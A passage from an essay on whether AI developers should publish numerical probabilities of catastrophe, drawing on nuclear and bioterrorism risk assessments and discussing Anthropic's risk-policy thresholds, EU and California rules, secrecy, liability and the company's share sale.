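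Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, cooling water escaped, and the operators misunderstood what was happening. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. After the accident, interest in probabilistic analysis revived, and it became a normal part of American nuclear regulation.

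Both sides of the argument can use this history. The study's total was unreliable, and the comparison with meteorites gave the public false confidence. But its account of which failures mattered most was valuable, and reviewers found the study's faults because the team had written down its assumptions.

AI developers would find it harder to estimate risk than Rasmussen's team did. The team had failure records for pumps, valves and other parts, and a reactor's design stays much the same for decades. Nobody has comparable records for the events that would make up an AI catastrophe, and a developer may replace its best model within months.

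### What happened with bioterrorism

The second precedent is closer to AI misuse. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a numerical assessment of bioterrorism risk. It covered 28 biological agents and used an event tree with 17 stages, from a group's choice of agent to the consequences of an attack. Experts supplied many of the probabilities.

A committee of the National Academies criticised the assessment severely in 2008. It objected mainly that the model treated terrorists' decisions like random mechanical failures, even though a terrorist who learns that a government has stockpiled a vaccine may choose a different disease. The committee also thought the model was more complicated than the evidence justified. It criticised the way the department scaled its results, because readers could compare the agents with one another but couldn't tell how large the risks were.

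AI estimates have the same weaknesses. Attackers can switch to a model with weaker safeguards, so one developer's improvements may shift the risk to other models instead of removing it. Murray and colleagues hold defences constant in their cyberattack models. Anthropic's estimate that serious sabotage would carry about half the expected harm of a global catastrophe is also purely relative.

A developer that published a precise figure could also mislead people about how much it knew. The $67.9 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues calculate looks like a measurement, but most of its inputs are assumptions. Anthropic's threshold of 0.6 on its research test is a smaller example, since it came from the judgement of the person who designed the test. Readers also tend to repeat a figure and drop the caveats, as they did with Lugar's "as high as 50%".

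Words don't remove this guesswork, however. Somebody at Anthropic still had to decide that the risk was "low" instead of "medium", and the reader can see even less of how they decided. The stronger objection to numbers is that officials who would treat "low" with caution might treat 0.01% as a fact.

### Words with numbers attached

Several fields compromise by giving each word a published range, as the climate panel's scale and Britain's risk register do. Both are too coarse for AI catastrophes. The panel's rarest category, "exceptionally unlikely", for example, covers everything from zero to 1%.

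Aviation has a scale built for rare disasters. American regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean about once in a billion flight hours or less often. The next category, "extremely remote", covers failures as frequent as once in ten million hours. Each step covers a factor of 100, so an engineer can place a failure in the right category without knowing its exact probability. Anthropic's published range for novel weapons spans a factor of 400, so it would overlap two or three categories of this width.

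A developer could also give only an upper limit, such as "less than 1 in 1,000 a year". This requires less knowledge than a best estimate, and later evidence can still show that the limit was too low. But a cautious developer may set the limit so high that it tells readers little.

### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice requires the companies that sign it to estimate both the probability and the severity of each major risk, using methods that are at least state of the art. But it leaves the format open, and its examples include a single word such as "moderate", a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", and a grid with percentages and sums in euros. A company can therefore comply without publishing or even calculating a probability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety section, and Meta declined to sign it.

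Anthropic's policy doesn't require a number either. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic's risk report to analyse the remaining absolute risk for each threat model, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. For each capability threshold, the policy also describes the "strong argument" that a developer should be able to make, for instance that its products will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't define "strong" or "significantly", and it acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

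Version 3.0 also changed the purpose of a rating. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had committed to reducing absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that if one company paused, less careful developers could end up in the lead. A rating is now weighed against benefits instead of serving as a pass mark, which makes it more important to estimate how large the risk is.

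### Changes in the thresholds

By August the policy was at version 3.4, and two of its thresholds had changed. The Anthropic report for that month has separate sections on the new wording for automated AI research and for novel weapons.

Version 3.0 set the threshold for AI research at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018–2024, into one. The August version, as Mowshowitz quotes it, refers to doubling the pace that held before AI began to speed up the work, and automation has to be the cause. Applying the later threshold therefore requires someone to separate AI's contribution from everything else that affects progress, such as spending on computers.

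The evidence changed as well. In February, the central question in the staff survey was whether a model could replace one entry-level researcher. In August, Anthropic concluded that its models could not fully substitute for its entire research staff. Both answers could be "no" even if the models had improved a great deal between February and August.

In version 3.0, the question for novel weapons was whether AI could "significantly help" a team with moderate resources. According to Mowshowitz, the question is now whether it could substitute for scarce human expertise. He considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries that it ignores other ways a model could help. The February and August ratings for novel weapons are both "low", but they are based on somewhat different questions. The misalignment ratings have a similar problem, since the February definition included innocent mistakes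 and the later one does not.

Some of these changes are probably improvements, because developers learn more about a threat as they study it. Still, Mowshowitz expects a company to change or work around a threshold if its model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects companies to act on a clear danger that their thresholds missed, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. If he is right, the judgement of the people running a company is a better guide to what it will do than its ratings and thresholds.

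If a company published the annual probability of a fixed event, such as an attack that kills more than 10,000 people, readers could compare its estimates from one report to the next, even if the company changed its thresholds or the evidence it used.

### Secrecy, liability and money

Developers keep some evidence secret. Anthropic's policy allows the company to redact a risk report for reasons that include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. The company must obtain a full outside review only if a report covers models that could dramatically accelerate research and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out, according to Mowshowitz.

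Other checks have been limited. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, then asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure that the model had a conflict of interest because it is a Claude model. Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review "relatively lightweight". They expect different terms for future work, after Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators.

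Secrecy is a poor explanation for why a published rating lacks a number. It does explain why outsiders can't check the rating, since a detailed account of how somebody might make a weapon could help an attacker. But stating that the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year would not help an attacker.

The law could give companies a reason to publish words instead of numbers. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it protects reasonable statements made in good faith. A court would find it easier to test "below 0.1%" than "very low". The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material", and in June Anthropic (2026) recommended a national definition in line with it. After a disaster, a published probability might help a plaintiff show that the company had foreseen the harm. But a lawyer could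 use "not negligible" in much the same way, so choosing words may offer little protection. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control of their systems. These lawsuits make the concern more pressing, but they don't show that liability has affected how any company writes its ratings.

Money may also discourage companies from publishing numbers. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. A public statement released the day before criticised the risks the company was taking, and more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes Hiscott and Hendrycks's newsletter, organised the statement, so it is not a neutral observer. Anthropic would presumably not have wanted headlines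 that week giving its own percentage for a catastrophe.

Yet Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Companies that sell shares have a legal reason to list everything that could go wrong, but they seldom give probabilities.

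The timing also counts against a purely financial explanation. Anthropic was already using "very low" in October 2025, more than a year before the sale. Three months before the sale, the company raised its ratings and disclosed several embarrassing failures that, in Mowshowitz's view, it did not have to reveal. Financial incentives may still have favored words over numbers, but the public evidence for that is circumstantial, while the technical difficulties are well documented.
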